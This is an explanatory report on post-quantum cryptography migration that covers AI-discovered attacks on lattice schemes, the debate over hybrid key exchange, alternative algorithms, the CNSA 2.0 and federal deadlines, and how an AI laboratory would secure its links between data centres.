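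The review group mainly advises continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because breaking today's methods would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support, hybrids of methods with different mathematical foundations, and systems in which engineers can replace an algorithm quickly. It also wants NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key encryption, even less efficient ones. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes the group's request that AI laboratories publish what they tried to break, what they couldn't break and how much effort they spent. These reports would be valuable, since a strong model's failed attack is evidence of security only if others know how thorough the attempt was.

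Governments kept their existing advice. The NSA's advisory, issued two days after the papers appeared, still told the owners of national security systems to put CNSA 2.0 first. On 3 December NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards. It also said it would retire the older methods sooner, but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update.

### Attacks that need no quantum computer

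Two other results from 2026 concern attacks on lattices that would run on ordinary computers. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing assumption that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially in the worst case. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, with up to three variables per condition, and the task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies them all. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, and a version of the proof passed a computer check in Lean, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

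Researchers have since used this work to design slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices, as IT-Administrator reports. Because the exponent in these attacks grows only a little more slowly than the size of the problem, they may save very little computation at the sizes people use, and they did not lead the review group to change its recommendation. But they make it less reassuring that Anthropic's algorithm needs an enormous quantum computer, because an improved version of these attacks would not need one.

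The July attack on HAWK had a clearer practical effect. HAWK, a lattice-based signature method, was a candidate in a NIST competition for additional signature standards and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, working with an Anthropic researcher who was not a lattice specialist. The model discovered a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, a way of rearranging the points that leaves the pattern unchanged. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but didn't know how to find one.

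The work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Estimates for the larger versions fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², as The Hacker News (2026) reports. Both are still impractical to attack. Restoring HAWK's security would have required keys twice as long, making it slower and less compact than its designers intended, so they withdrew it.

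The attack is specific to HAWK, and a broken signature doesn't expose recorded traffic, but the attack gives a rough idea of how much security a sudden discovery can remove from a lattice method. It cut the exponent for HAWK's largest version by 37 percent. By one conservative measure, the best attack takes about 2¹⁸² steps against ML-KEM-768 and 2²⁵⁶ against ML-KEM-1024. If their exponents fell by the same share, ML-KEM-768 would drop to about 2¹¹⁵, which is uncomfortably low for a secret that must last fifty years, while ML-KEM-1024 would still need about 2¹⁶².

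### Whether to keep the elliptic curve

The usual hybrid key exchange runs X25519 and ML-KEM side by side and feeds both shared secrets into the key-derivation function. Cloudflare uses hybrids for web traffic and says its IPsec service also uses them for encrypted links between company networks. Government agencies disagree about whether running two exchanges instead of one is worthwhile.

The NSA prefers ML-KEM alone for national security systems. It says it is confident in the algorithms on its list, and that hybrids make products more complicated to build and test. That complexity is a drawback because attackers exploit software mistakes far more often than mathematical weaknesses. A hybrid also requires a second migration if the owner later wants to remove the elliptic curve. The agency makes exceptions where a protocol needs a hybrid to work properly.

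The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and the BSI, have recommended hybrids instead. They consider the post-quantum methods too new to rely on alone, and want the transition to leave nobody less secure than before. ANSSI has suggested that products might drop the older method after 2030.

Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed X25519, makes the most forceful case for hybrids. In a June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog, he asked why anyone would discard a low-overhead protection that is already widely used. He argues that flaws in new ML-KEM software are one reason to keep that protection, and that the debate about structured lattices covers only one of several ways ML-KEM might fail. He also distrusts the NSA's advice because of the agency's past, including its part in a random-number standard with a suspected back door. Bernstein has a stake in the debate because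 he helped design NTRU Prime, which lost to ML-KEM's predecessor in NIST's competition. But the NTRU Prime team warned in October 2021 that lattice methods were riskier than most people acknowledged, and this autumn's results make that warning look more reasonable.

Harvesting favours the hybrid, because a company can't replace the encryption on traffic that an adversary has already recorded. Suppose a hospital sends records using ML-KEM alone from 2027, and a researcher finds a practical attack on structured lattices in 2040. The hospital could change its encryption within weeks, but an adversary could still read thirteen years of recorded traffic. With signatures, replacing the broken method in time solves most of the problem, so the NSA's preference for a single method is easier to defend for signatures than for key establishment.

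In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum key exchange, on real web connections. Three years later, researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Anyone who recorded the test connections can now recover their SIKE secrets, but still can't read the traffic, because the companies had combined SIKE with X25519, a conventional key exchange.

However, a hybrid with an elliptic curve helps only if an adversary can break the lattice scheme but not the curve. Let *ℓ* be the chance that an adversary can break ML-KEM within the secrecy lifetime, and *c* the chance of breaking X25519 in the same period. If the two are independent, the risk is *ℓ* for ML-KEM alone and *ℓ* × *c* for the hybrid.

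| Secrecy lifetime | *ℓ* | *c* | ML-KEM alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 5% | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| 50 years | 15% | 95% | 15% | 14.25% |

The values of *ℓ* and the 95 percent are only illustrations. The hybrid removes nine-tenths of the risk to short-lived secrets such as ordinary model weights, but very little of the risk to a medical record, because a quantum computer will probably have broken the curve long before the record becomes harmless. The two chances may not be independent, because AI models that become good enough at mathematics to break lattices might also break elliptic curves.

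The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have kept secret may already have reduced the protection from the older half of a hybrid. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, according to thezvi's timeline of that week. Their decision is a good reason to choose another available curve for a new hybrid, though it doesn't prove that P-256 is weak.

Combining X25519 with ML-KEM in a hybrid adds only 64 bytes to each connection compared with ML-KEM alone. If X25519 is broken, a correctly implemented hybrid is still at least as strong as ML-KEM. An AI laboratory should use the hybrid for its own links, and ML-KEM alone only where a government customer requires it. For secrets that must last for decades, the laboratory also needs a second method that a quantum computer can't break.

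### HQC and other mathematical foundations

NIST selected HQC as its backup for ML-KEM in March 2025 and planned to finish the standard in 2027. HQC relies on error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the recipient can correct errors. The sender encodes a random value and adds far more errors than the code can correct. The recipient uses a secret key to cancel most of them and the code to correct the rest. An eavesdropper has to decode the message with all of its errors, and decades of work have produced no fast way to do this with a code that looks random.

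An attack on lattices probably wouldn't affect HQC, so a hybrid of HQC and a lattice-based scheme would still protect a recording even after a quantum computer had broken X25519. But HQC also saves space by making each row of a large table a shifted copy of the one before, so its security still relies on that structure.

Two older designs avoid most of this structure but send more data. FrodoKEM uses unstructured lattices, and Anthropic's papers increased confidence in them. Classic McEliece uses a kind of error-correcting code that Robert McEliece proposed for encryption in 1978, and it has withstood attacks better than almost any other public-key method. Germany's BSI recommends both.

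| Method, largest version | What it relies on | Bytes per key exchange |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-1024 | Structured lattices | 3,136 |
| HQC | Structured codes | About 21,700 |
| FrodoKEM | Unstructured lattices | About 43,200 |
| Classic McEliece | Codes with little visible structure | About 1.36 million |

Classic McEliece would add more than a megabyte to each connection, which is far too much for a website visit but less than a millionth of the transfer for a two-terabyte checkpoint. Internet standards are designed for small key exchanges because most connections are small, but a laboratory that controls both ends of a link can use larger ones. The main obstacle is that few commercial products support these methods, and a laboratory that wrote its own implementation could easily introduce a worse weakness than the one it was trying to avoid. HQC will be the practical choice once NIST publishes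 the standard and suppliers adopt it.

### Keys carried by courier

Two sites that belong to the same organisation can share a key without sending anything over the network. An employee can generate 32 random bytes at one data centre, store them on a tamper-resistant device and carry them to the other. Someone who records the link never sees this key and can't calculate it from the recording, even with a quantum computer or a mathematical advance. AES-256 can then encrypt the traffic with a key derived from those bytes.

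A true one-time pad, delivered physically as Soviet missions' pads were in the 1940s, would avoid relying even on AES. But the pad has to be as long as the message, so a two-terabyte checkpoint would need two terabytes of random data. A courier who can carry that much could carry the encrypted checkpoint instead. With AES-256, a 32-byte key is enough to protect years of traffic.

If the two sites rely on the key alone, a thief who copies it in 2030 can decrypt everything they have sent since 2027. The sites can prevent this by replacing the key each day with its hash and erasing the old key. A thief could then easily compute later keys from the stolen one but would find it hard to compute earlier ones, so the theft would not expose earlier traffic.

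Mixing the couriered key with the result of a hybrid key exchange is safer still, because an attacker would have to steal the key and break both X25519 and ML-KEM. An internet standard published in 2020 describes how to mix a pre-shared key into the key exchange for encrypted links between networks. The NSA has accepted pre-shared keys as protection against quantum computers in some government systems.

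Couriered keys work well for a few sites but become unmanageable for many. If every pair of sites has its own key, *n* sites need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, so five data centres need 10 and a thousand offices need 499,500. A company can't send a courier to every chatbot user, so it still needs ML-KEM to protect the conversations users send. It could use couriered keys for the links between its own data centres, where it copies the model weights and stored conversations that an adversary would most want to record.

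### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution sends a key as single particles of light. In the original 1984 design, the sender encodes each random bit in a photon's polarisation, using one of two settings chosen at random. The recipient measures each photon with a randomly chosen setting. The sender and recipient then compare settings over an ordinary connection and keep only the bits for which the settings matched.

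An eavesdropper has to measure a photon to copy it, but doesn't know which setting to use. Half of the measurements will use the wrong setting, and the replacement photon the eavesdropper sends on will then give the recipient the wrong bit half the time. Intercepting every photon therefore causes errors in about a quarter of the bits that the sender and recipient keep. The two sides compare a sample of these bits and discard the key if they find too many errors.

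This seems ideal against harvesting, because no recording of the photons exists for anyone to decrypt later. The NSA nevertheless advises against using it for national security systems unless its limitations are overcome, and the French and German agencies, which disagree with the NSA about hybrids, are sceptical too. The NSA gives five reasons:

- The method doesn't establish who is at the other end. An attacker could sit in the middle and exchange separate keys with both sides, so they still need signatures or a key shared in advance.
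- It needs special equipment, and engineers can't add it to an existing network as a software update.
- Long distances need relay stations, which raise the cost and give insiders more opportunities to steal keys.
- The security of a real system depends on its hardware, and researchers have broken several commercial ones by exploiting flaws in their detectors.
- An attacker can stop the two sides from agreeing on a key just by disturbing the light.

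A future break of ML-DSA would be less serious for recorded traffic than it may appear. NEC and IBM Japan recently combined quantum key distribution with post-quantum encryption and used ML-DSA certificates to confirm each side's identity, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. Someone who broke ML-DSA in 2040 could impersonate either side from then on, but couldn't intercept photons sent in 2026.

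Distance is a harder problem. Good optical fibre loses about 0.2 decibels of light per kilometre, so 1 percent of the photons remain after 100 kilometres and one in a million after 300. An amplifier can't help, because it would have to copy the photons. Over longer routes, operators use relay stations that receive the key, hold it in readable form and send it on through the next stretch. An intruder at any relay can copy the key without causing errors in the light. If two data centres are close enough to manage without relays, a courier can drive between them in an afternoon with enough random keys to last for years.

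## What the CNSA 2.0 timetable requires, date by date

From 1 January 2027, owners of national security systems may buy only equipment that complies with CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms. By the end of 2030, they must remove equipment that can't support it, and by the end of 2031, everything that remains must be using it. Written exceptions can change any of these dates, and an older timetable that runs to 2033 still causes confusion.

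### Who has to comply

The NSA's director sets the cryptographic rules for national security systems. According to MeriTalk's summary of the definition, these include systems used for codebreaking, military command and weapons, as well as those with classified data. An NSA presentation, Stern (2026), *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, also lists GPS and NIPRNet, a Pentagon network for unclassified information, so a system can qualify even if it holds nothing classified.

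In the December 2024 edition of *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ*, NSA addresses its requirements to the owners and operators of national security systems and to their vendors. It says it isn't dictating algorithms to anyone else.

An AI laboratory's own links between data centres are therefore outside the rules, even if they carry model weights worth billions of dollars. The rules apply when the laboratory builds or runs a national security system, for example by installing a model on one of the Pentagon's classified networks, as eight companies agreed to do in May 2026. They also apply to products with encryption that the laboratory sells for use in such a system. The laboratory has to choose its own deadlines for the rest of its work.

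### From an announcement to a binding policy

The NSA announced CNSA 2.0 in September 2022, when NIST had chosen its main post-quantum methods but hadn't finished the standards. It told owners of national security systems to plan and budget for the change, but not to use the new algorithms on working networks until government programmes had vetted them. In the meantime, owners had to keep using CNSA 1.0. Its public-key methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys and the elliptic curve P-384, are all vulnerable to quantum attack.

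In NSA's April 2024 edition of the FAQ, the agency gave what it called its current view on timing for each class of equipment.

| Class of equipment | Support and prefer CNSA 2.0 by | Use only CNSA 2.0 by |
|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware signing | 2025, where available | 2030 |
| Web browsers, web servers and cloud services | 2025 | 2033 |
| Traditional networking equipment, such as VPNs and routers | 2026 | 2030 |
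| Operating systems | 2027 | 2033 |
| Niche equipment, such as devices with little memory and large certificate systems | 2030 | 2033 |
| Custom applications and legacy equipment | No date | Update or replace by 2033 |

A device supports an algorithm if it can run it, and prefers the algorithm if it chooses it whenever the device at the other end can run it too. If the other device can't, a device that prefers the new algorithm still falls back to an older method, and anyone recording that connection gets a quantum-vulnerable key exchange. The exposure ends on every link only when devices reject the old methods, which the last column requires. Hybrids remain possible after that date, but the NSA will no longer approve CNSA 1.0 algorithms on their own.

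The class list was a plan. The binding rule is CNSSP 15, a policy of the Committee on National Security Systems that specifies which public algorithms may protect these systems. The NSA's FAQ calls the latest revision the 2024 update, while Stern's slides date it to 2025. It replaced CNSA 1.0 with CNSA 2.0 and set three general dates:

- From 1 January 2027, all new acquisitions must comply with CNSA 2.0.
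- By 31 December 2030, owners must phase out all equipment and services that can't support it.
- By 31 December 2031, use of the CNSA 2.0 algorithms is mandatory.

Each date applies "unless otherwise noted." By the end of 2030, devices must be able to run the new algorithms, and by the end of 2031 they must actually be running them. The year in between gives owners time to switch on the algorithms once every device supports them.

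### Whether the end date is 2031, 2033 or 2035

All three years appear in government documents. Ivezic (2024), in *NSA Updates CNSA 2.0 Guidance After NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Standards*, wrote that the dates for each class, including 2033, remained in force after the December 2024 edition of the FAQ. But that edition replaced the class list with the three dates from CNSSP 15.

Later documents support the 2031 date. Stern's slides from March 2026 show that all national security systems should be quantum-resistant in 2031. According to a footnote, some product lines may get their own timeline, but this one applies unless separate guidance is issued. The *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) has the same deadlines of 31 December 2030 and 31 December 2031.

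Owners should therefore plan for 2031 unless the NSA has confirmed in writing that 2033 applies to their type of product. The new default is two years earlier than the old target for browsers, cloud services and operating systems, and slightly later for VPNs and routers, which the old list required to reach exclusive use by 2030. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* records another update to the NSA's FAQ in October 2026, so anyone relying on an exception should check that edition. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA restated the 2027 and 2030 dates in the same month.

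National Security Memorandum 10, which President Biden signed in May 2022, set the goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. The NSA still intends all national security systems to be quantum-resistant by that year, and CNSSP 15 is meant to make most of their commercial equipment quantum-resistant sooner. The 2035 date matters mainly for systems with written exceptions and for specially built, high-grade encryption devices, which follow separate rules.

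### Waivers and product validation

When the revised CNSSP 15 came out, it cancelled the waivers that system owners had received over the previous eight years. Owners of systems that didn't meet CNSA 1.0 had six months to comply with CNSA 2.0, or 90 days to request a new waiver. They could not comply by upgrading only to CNSA 1.0. Both deadlines have passed.

The wording on exceptions has also become stricter. In April 2024 the NSA allowed a commercial product without CNSA 2.0 if it had gone through the waiver process, but by December it required specific written guidance from the agency. The officials who authorise each system must report any departure from the rules, and owners must report their quantum-vulnerable systems every year until they comply fully. *CNSA 2.0 and the Future of Security* (Stern, 2025) quotes the policy as including new acquisitions in those reports.

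Another policy, CNSSP 11, requires all commercial products that agencies buy for national security systems to also meet the requirements of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) (DoD Inspector General, 2025). NIAP oversees the independent laboratories that test commercial security products and publishes a list of the products that pass. The laboratories test each type of product against a protection profile, a document that sets out what the product must do.

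NIAP's own dates are later than the purchasing deadline. atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, by a company that tests such products, describes them:

| Date | What NIAP will do |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Stop accepting products for evaluation unless they meet at least CNSA 1.0 |
| 1 July 2027 | Stop listing products that don't meet CNSA 1.0 |
| 1 January 2028 | Accept only products that meet CNSA 2.0 in every cryptographic function |
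| 1 January 2029 | Stop listing products that don't meet CNSA 2.0 |

NIAP could therefore add a quantum-vulnerable product to its list as late as December 2028, almost two years after CNSSP 15 generally stops agencies from buying one. The policies are compatible because the NSA allows exceptions in the protection profiles. According to Stern, the NSA planned to rewrite all of its own profiles by the end of 2026. Every rewritten profile requires at least quantum-resistant software updates, and many require full quantum resistance. A listed product may therefore protect its updates against quantum attack but not its traffic, so buyers need to read the profile as well as the list.

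Many products also need NIST to validate their cryptographic module. Ivezic estimated in 2024 that this took 12 to 18 months. At that pace, a vendor that started in January 2027 would finish between January and July 2028. NIAP will give priority to fully compliant products, according to atsec, so a vendor that submits an older design may wait longer.

### A VPN gateway bought in February 2027

If a military command buys a VPN gateway in February 2027 to encrypt traffic between two bases, the gateway must comply with CNSA 2.0 unless its protection profile allows something else. The rule applies to purchases from 1 January 2027, and the NSA expects new deployments to comply from the same date, so signing the contract in December 2026 and deploying the gateway in February wouldn't avoid it.

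The command first checks that NIAP has listed the model, then looks at how the gateway agrees on keys. Most such gateways use the IKEv2 protocol, whose first messages are unencrypted and cause problems if they are too large. An ML-KEM-1024 public key is 1,568 bytes, more than the 1,500 bytes that usually fit in one network packet. The gateway therefore starts with a small elliptic-curve exchange and uses the resulting key to encrypt a second exchange with ML-KEM-1024. It derives the final keys from both exchanges.

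The NSA expects to keep this hybrid for the foreseeable future, although it generally prefers ML-KEM alone. P-384 in the gateway's settings is not a reason to reject the gateway, as long as ML-KEM-1024 is there too. The gateway at the other base needs to support the hybrid as well, or the two will fall back to the old exchange.

The command also has to check how the gateway verifies its firmware. For this, the NSA accepts ML-DSA-87 or the hash-based schemes LMS and XMSS. In November 2026 the NSA and its partners published questions for buyers to ask suppliers. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA, ASD Issue Vendor PQC Readiness Questions* reports that the questions include whether any cryptography is fixed in the hardware and when each version of the product will support post-quantum methods.

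If the profile makes an exception and the gateway can use only P-384 when it arrives, the command has until the end of 2030 to make it support CNSA 2.0 and until the end of 2031 to switch to the new algorithms. By then, an adversary tapping the line could have recorded almost five years of quantum-vulnerable traffic, even if the command followed every rule. A buyer with secrets that last for decades should refuse such a gateway even if the profile permits it.

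### A router bought in 2024

Suppose an agency bought a NIAP-validated router that met CNSA 1.0 for a national security system in 2024. The NSA let such equipment stay in use for the life of its validation and promised not to enforce any transition before the end of 2025. The agency must include the router in its yearly reports. The earlier schedule, organized by equipment class, called for routers to support and prefer CNSA 2.0 by 2026, but the firm deadline is the end of 2030.

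If the router has enough memory and processing power, a software update can add ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. The agency can then keep the router, provided it is using both algorithms by the end of 2031.

A harder case is a router that can run ML-KEM but checks its firmware against an RSA key built into a chip. Switching to ML-KEM protects new traffic from later decryption, but an attacker with a quantum computer could still forge a signature and install malicious firmware. The NSA wants CNSA 2.0 in software-update mechanisms too, so the agency should plan to replace the router by the end of 2030. The agency must also replace any router that can't run ML-KEM.

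An agency that bought a router in 2024 and waits until the deadline to update it will have sent up to seven years of recordable traffic through it. Updating the router in 2027 would cut that to about three years, and would require no new hardware if the router can run the new methods.

### The NSA's advisory of 2 December 2026

In a news release on 2 December 2026, the NSA urged owners not to wait for these dates. It asked them to prioritize CNSA 2.0, write it into purchasing contracts and plan for hardware replacement. It also asked for new systems to have enough spare memory and processing power to accept future algorithms. This supports crypto-agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system that uses it.

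A more practical document, *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*, sets out six steps. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* and TecnoAndroid's *NSA, sei passi per accelerare la crittografia post quantistica* describe them:

1. Make an inventory of where the organisation uses cryptography, including web connections, VPNs, remote administration, wi-fi, certificates and code signing. Start with systems whose algorithms are on neither CNSA list.
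2. Move web servers and load balancers (machines that spread traffic among servers) to TLS 1.3, turn on post-quantum key exchange and remove the weaker elliptic-curve and Diffie-Hellman options. Where TLS 1.3 isn't possible, use TLS 1.2 with CNSA 1.0 and add the server to a mitigation plan.
3. Set up certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of other machines, and roots of trust that can handle the new signatures.
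4. Reissue certificates and sign software and firmware again with the new algorithms.
5. Install suppliers' updates that add post-quantum methods, beginning with systems exposed to the internet, and don't leave the old settings switched on.
6. Isolate and monitor systems that can't yet change, and plan to replace their hardware.

The first steps are those that bring quick results across the most systems. The NSA said that updating TLS servers often needs only a configuration change and little help from suppliers. The second step is also the best one against harvesting, because it protects traffic from the day it takes effect. A hybrid with ML-KEM-768 would also protect that traffic but wouldn't satisfy CNSA 2.0.

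Even so, a complete change will take years. Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations can't replace all their cryptography tomorrow, but can make a plan to do it soon. None of the six steps requires a national security system, so an AI laboratory can follow them in the same order.

### The rules for civilian agencies

Other federal systems follow a separate timetable. Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, concerns the move to NIST's standards, according to the White House text. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued detailed instructions two days later in memorandum M-26-15. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) excludes national security systems.

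The order's earlier deadlines cover high-value assets and high-impact systems, where a breach would do the most damage. OMB added other systems with highly sensitive data to this group. The remaining systems have until 2035.

| Date | National security systems | Civilian federal systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New acquisitions must comply with CNSA 2.0 | |
| 2 January 2030 | | Agencies must support TLS 1.3 |
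| 31 December 2030 | Equipment that can't support CNSA 2.0 must be gone | Priority systems must use quantum-resistant key establishment |
| 31 December 2031 | Use of CNSA 2.0 is mandatory | Priority systems must use quantum-resistant signatures |
| 2033 | Old target for some classes, valid only if the NSA confirms it | |
| 2035 | Goal for any system still left | Goal for all remaining systems |

Civilian agencies had 120 days, until 22 October, to submit migration plans with priorities, costs and staffing. MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration* reports that they must prioritize replacing or shutting down systems that can run neither post-quantum nor hybrid cryptography. The executive order may also affect AI laboratories that sell to civilian agencies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the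 order tells the council that writes federal purchasing rules to make contractors meet federal cybersecurity standards by 2030.

NIST's report IR 8547, finished on 27 October 2026, sets dates for algorithms rather than systems. NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable public-key methods after 2030, which means owners may still use them but must accept the risk. After 2035 it will disallow them, so nobody following its standards may use them to protect new data. These dates may soon change, because NIST announced on 3 December that it would retire them sooner.

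According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years from the finished standard to full use. At that pace, the change that began with the August 2024 standards would finish between 2034 and 2044. The 2030 and 2031 deadlines allow only six or seven years, so agencies will have to move faster than they have before.

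The War Department's strategy applies the 2030 and 2031 dates to all of its systems, including those that aren't national security systems, while civilian agencies can leave their less important systems until 2035. The department also doesn't count a system as fully post-quantum if its key exchange is post-quantum but its signatures aren't.

The War Department is also stricter than the NSA about secret keys shared in advance. The NSA's FAQ describes such keys as better short-term protection than unvalidated post-quantum methods. The department wants commercial systems that rely on them for quantum resistance removed by the end of 2030, and has told its components not to buy or test new ones. It exempts systems that distributed keys this way before 2010 and high-grade devices that get their keys from the NSA. Its planners worry about giving more people and machines access to keys and about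 keeping keys in use for longer. A laboratory can still send keys by courier for its own links, but it can't offer them to the department as protection against quantum computers.

Other countries have chosen similar years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish migrating by 2035. Australian planning guidance sets the date at the end of 2030, closer to the American deadline for sensitive systems.

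### Why firmware came first

The NSA told system owners to change software and firmware signing first, even though only key establishment is exposed to harvesting. If present exposure were the only consideration, key establishment should have come first.

The NSA's reason is that owners often can't change how a device checks its updates, so their choice of device in 2025 may still matter in 2045. The device also needs a quantum-resistant check before its owner can safely install later updates. The NSA calls the danger of forged signatures "trust now, exploit later".

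The choice was easier because NIST had already standardised LMS and XMSS, and vendors could get their implementations validated, while ML-KEM didn't become a standard until August 2024. A serious drawback of LMS and XMSS is that the signer must never reuse a one-time key, so it has to keep a reliable record of which keys it has used. This is manageable for a company that signs a few firmware releases a year, but not for a web server that signs thousands of connections an hour.

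Another reason Stern gives to start early on signatures is that a partial change does much less for them than for key exchange. Suppose a share *p* of the devices on a network can use the new key exchange, and any two devices are equally likely to communicate. Both ends need to support it, so the share of protected connections is *p*². When half the devices have changed, a quarter of the connections are safe from harvesting. At 90 percent the figure is 81 percent, and at 99 percent it is 98 percent.

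Moving 99 percent of a network's devices to post-quantum signatures may not protect them if the other 1 percent still have only old certificates, because the rest of the network has to keep accepting those certificates. An attacker who can forge an old certificate can pose as one of the remaining devices and connect to any other device. The network becomes safe from this attack only when its owner stops accepting old certificates altogether.

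Stern's suggested schedule for an organisation reflects both points. In the starting year, the organisation buys only equipment with a quantum-resistant root of trust. New devices begin using post-quantum key exchange one year after the start and get post-quantum credentials after two. After three years, the organisation switches fully to the new protocols and starts retiring equipment that can't support them. From the fourth year after the start, it considers switching off its old certificate system. An organisation that started in 2027 would reach this last stage in 2031, which matches CNSSP 15 but leaves no time for delays.

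The dates suit signatures fairly well. If a capable quantum computer arrives in the mid-2030s, owners who meet the deadline will have replaced their old signatures several years earlier. For key establishment, the same deadline leaves a lot of traffic exposed. Suppose a system carries documents that must stay secret for ten years, and its old key establishment is broken at the start of 2036. Every document it sent using that method since the start of 2026 is then at risk. That is six years of documents if the owner changes at the end of 2031, or two if the owner changes at the end of 2027.

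Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, made a similar complaint about the civilian timetable. Citing harvesting, she told FedScoop that 2031 was "too late. Way too late" (*Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*). The civilian rules at least require key establishment to move to post-quantum algorithms a year before signatures.

The NSA had some reason to hold back on key establishment in 2022, because the break of the candidate SIKE that year showed the danger of relying on a method before experts had tested it thoroughly. But a hybrid of old and new methods, which Cloudflare was already using, would have kept the old protection. The NSA's caution probably left government traffic open to harvesting for longer than necessary, although some owners could use shared secret keys in the meantime. An organisation that is free to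 choose its own order should change its key exchange now and require quantum-resistant firmware checks in everything it buys.

### How ready the agencies are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of 24 major agencies on 6 October 2026. It checked whether they had listed their vulnerable systems, estimated the cost of changing them and tested the new cryptography. None had fully done all three.

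| Preparation | Fully done | Partly done | Barely or not started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of vulnerable systems, in order of priority | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| Estimate of the funding needed | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| Tests of post-quantum cryptography | 0 | 1 | 23 |

The one agency that had made any progress on testing had only researched which products it might test, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*. Eighteen agencies said they lacked staff who knew enough about cryptography to make an inventory. According to MeriTalk's *GAO*, only five agencies used automated tools to check their inventories, and officials at 15 told the auditors that it was too early for such tools or that they were waiting for advice on which to use.

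The audit covered February 2024 to September 2025, so it ended before the executive order and the deadline for migration plans, and some agencies have probably improved since. It also measured agencies against OMB's guidance, not the NSA's, and contains little about national security systems. But the size of the task hasn't changed. One department told the auditors that its unclassified systems support more than four million devices, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*. To have all of them ready by the end of 2030, the department would need to check about 2,700 devices a day from now on, and update or replace them where necessary.

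## Moving the links that carry weights and data, and checking the result

An AI laboratory has a much smaller job than a federal department with four million devices. It controls both ends of the links that carry its weights and stored conversations, so it can change them without waiting for anyone outside. A sensible order of work is:

1. List every path by which data leaves a building.
2. Note how the two ends of each path agree on a key.
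3. Change the paths with the longest-lived data first.
4. Capture some traffic on each path to test the change.
5. Switch off the old methods, then check that they no longer work.

### Listing the paths

An inventory works best if it starts with the cables and radio links that leave each building, then lists what runs over them. One that starts with applications tends to miss equipment that nobody thinks of as software. The Department of War's *Preparing for Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*, a memo of 18 November 2025, calls for an inventory that includes door-access systems, mobile devices and drones. A laboratory might add video calls, code hosting, and the small controllers that let engineers restart a server from home.

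Each entry needs to name the two machines where the encryption starts and stops, because an encrypted connection often ends earlier on the route than its owner thinks. The entries below are typical.

| Path | Where the encryption starts and stops | Common key establishment | Longest-lived contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights copied between sites | A switch or gateway at each site | A shared secret key, or an elliptic curve | Anything the model has memorised |
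| User conversations | Browser to delivery network, then delivery network to laboratory | Hybrid on the first stretch, often a curve on the second | Health and other personal details |
| Remote administration | Engineer's laptop to server | SSH, hybrid only if both ends are recent | Passwords and file keys |
| Off-site backups | Backup software to storage company | TLS, with file keys encrypted under RSA | Everything above |

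Engineers can find forgotten paths by recording a week of handshakes at each site's border and counting how many use each key-establishment method. According to iTnews, the NSA recommends this kind of live monitoring for systems that can't yet change. It's just as useful for finding systems nobody listed.

Cloudflare divides its remaining work by difficulty, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its ordinary teams convert standard uses such as TLS, engineers survey custom protocols and hardware by hand, and the company asks suppliers how ready they are. A laboratory should write to its suppliers on the first day, since their answers may take months. Patricia Titus of the security company Abnormal AI told the magazine that suppliers put off post-quantum work when customers don't ask for it.

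The laboratory should convert paths in the order of their ranking by secrecy lifetime and harm, with two exceptions. It should immediately make any change that takes only an afternoon, whatever the link carries, and it should order any new hardware early. The Department of War also lets planners retire a service instead of converting it, which is often the best choice for a nightly copy that nobody uses.

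### Links between data centres

Two common systems encrypt whole links. MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic between neighbouring devices, such as the switches at either end of a fibre. IPsec encrypts packets between two gateways, and those packets can cross other companies' routers on the way.

In the usual MACsec arrangement, engineers install the same long-term secret key on both switches. One switch generates a random traffic key, encrypts it under a key derived from the long-term key and sends it to the other. Every step uses symmetric encryption, so a quantum computer has no public-key exchange to break. The laboratory still has to select AES-256, because the default is AES-128.

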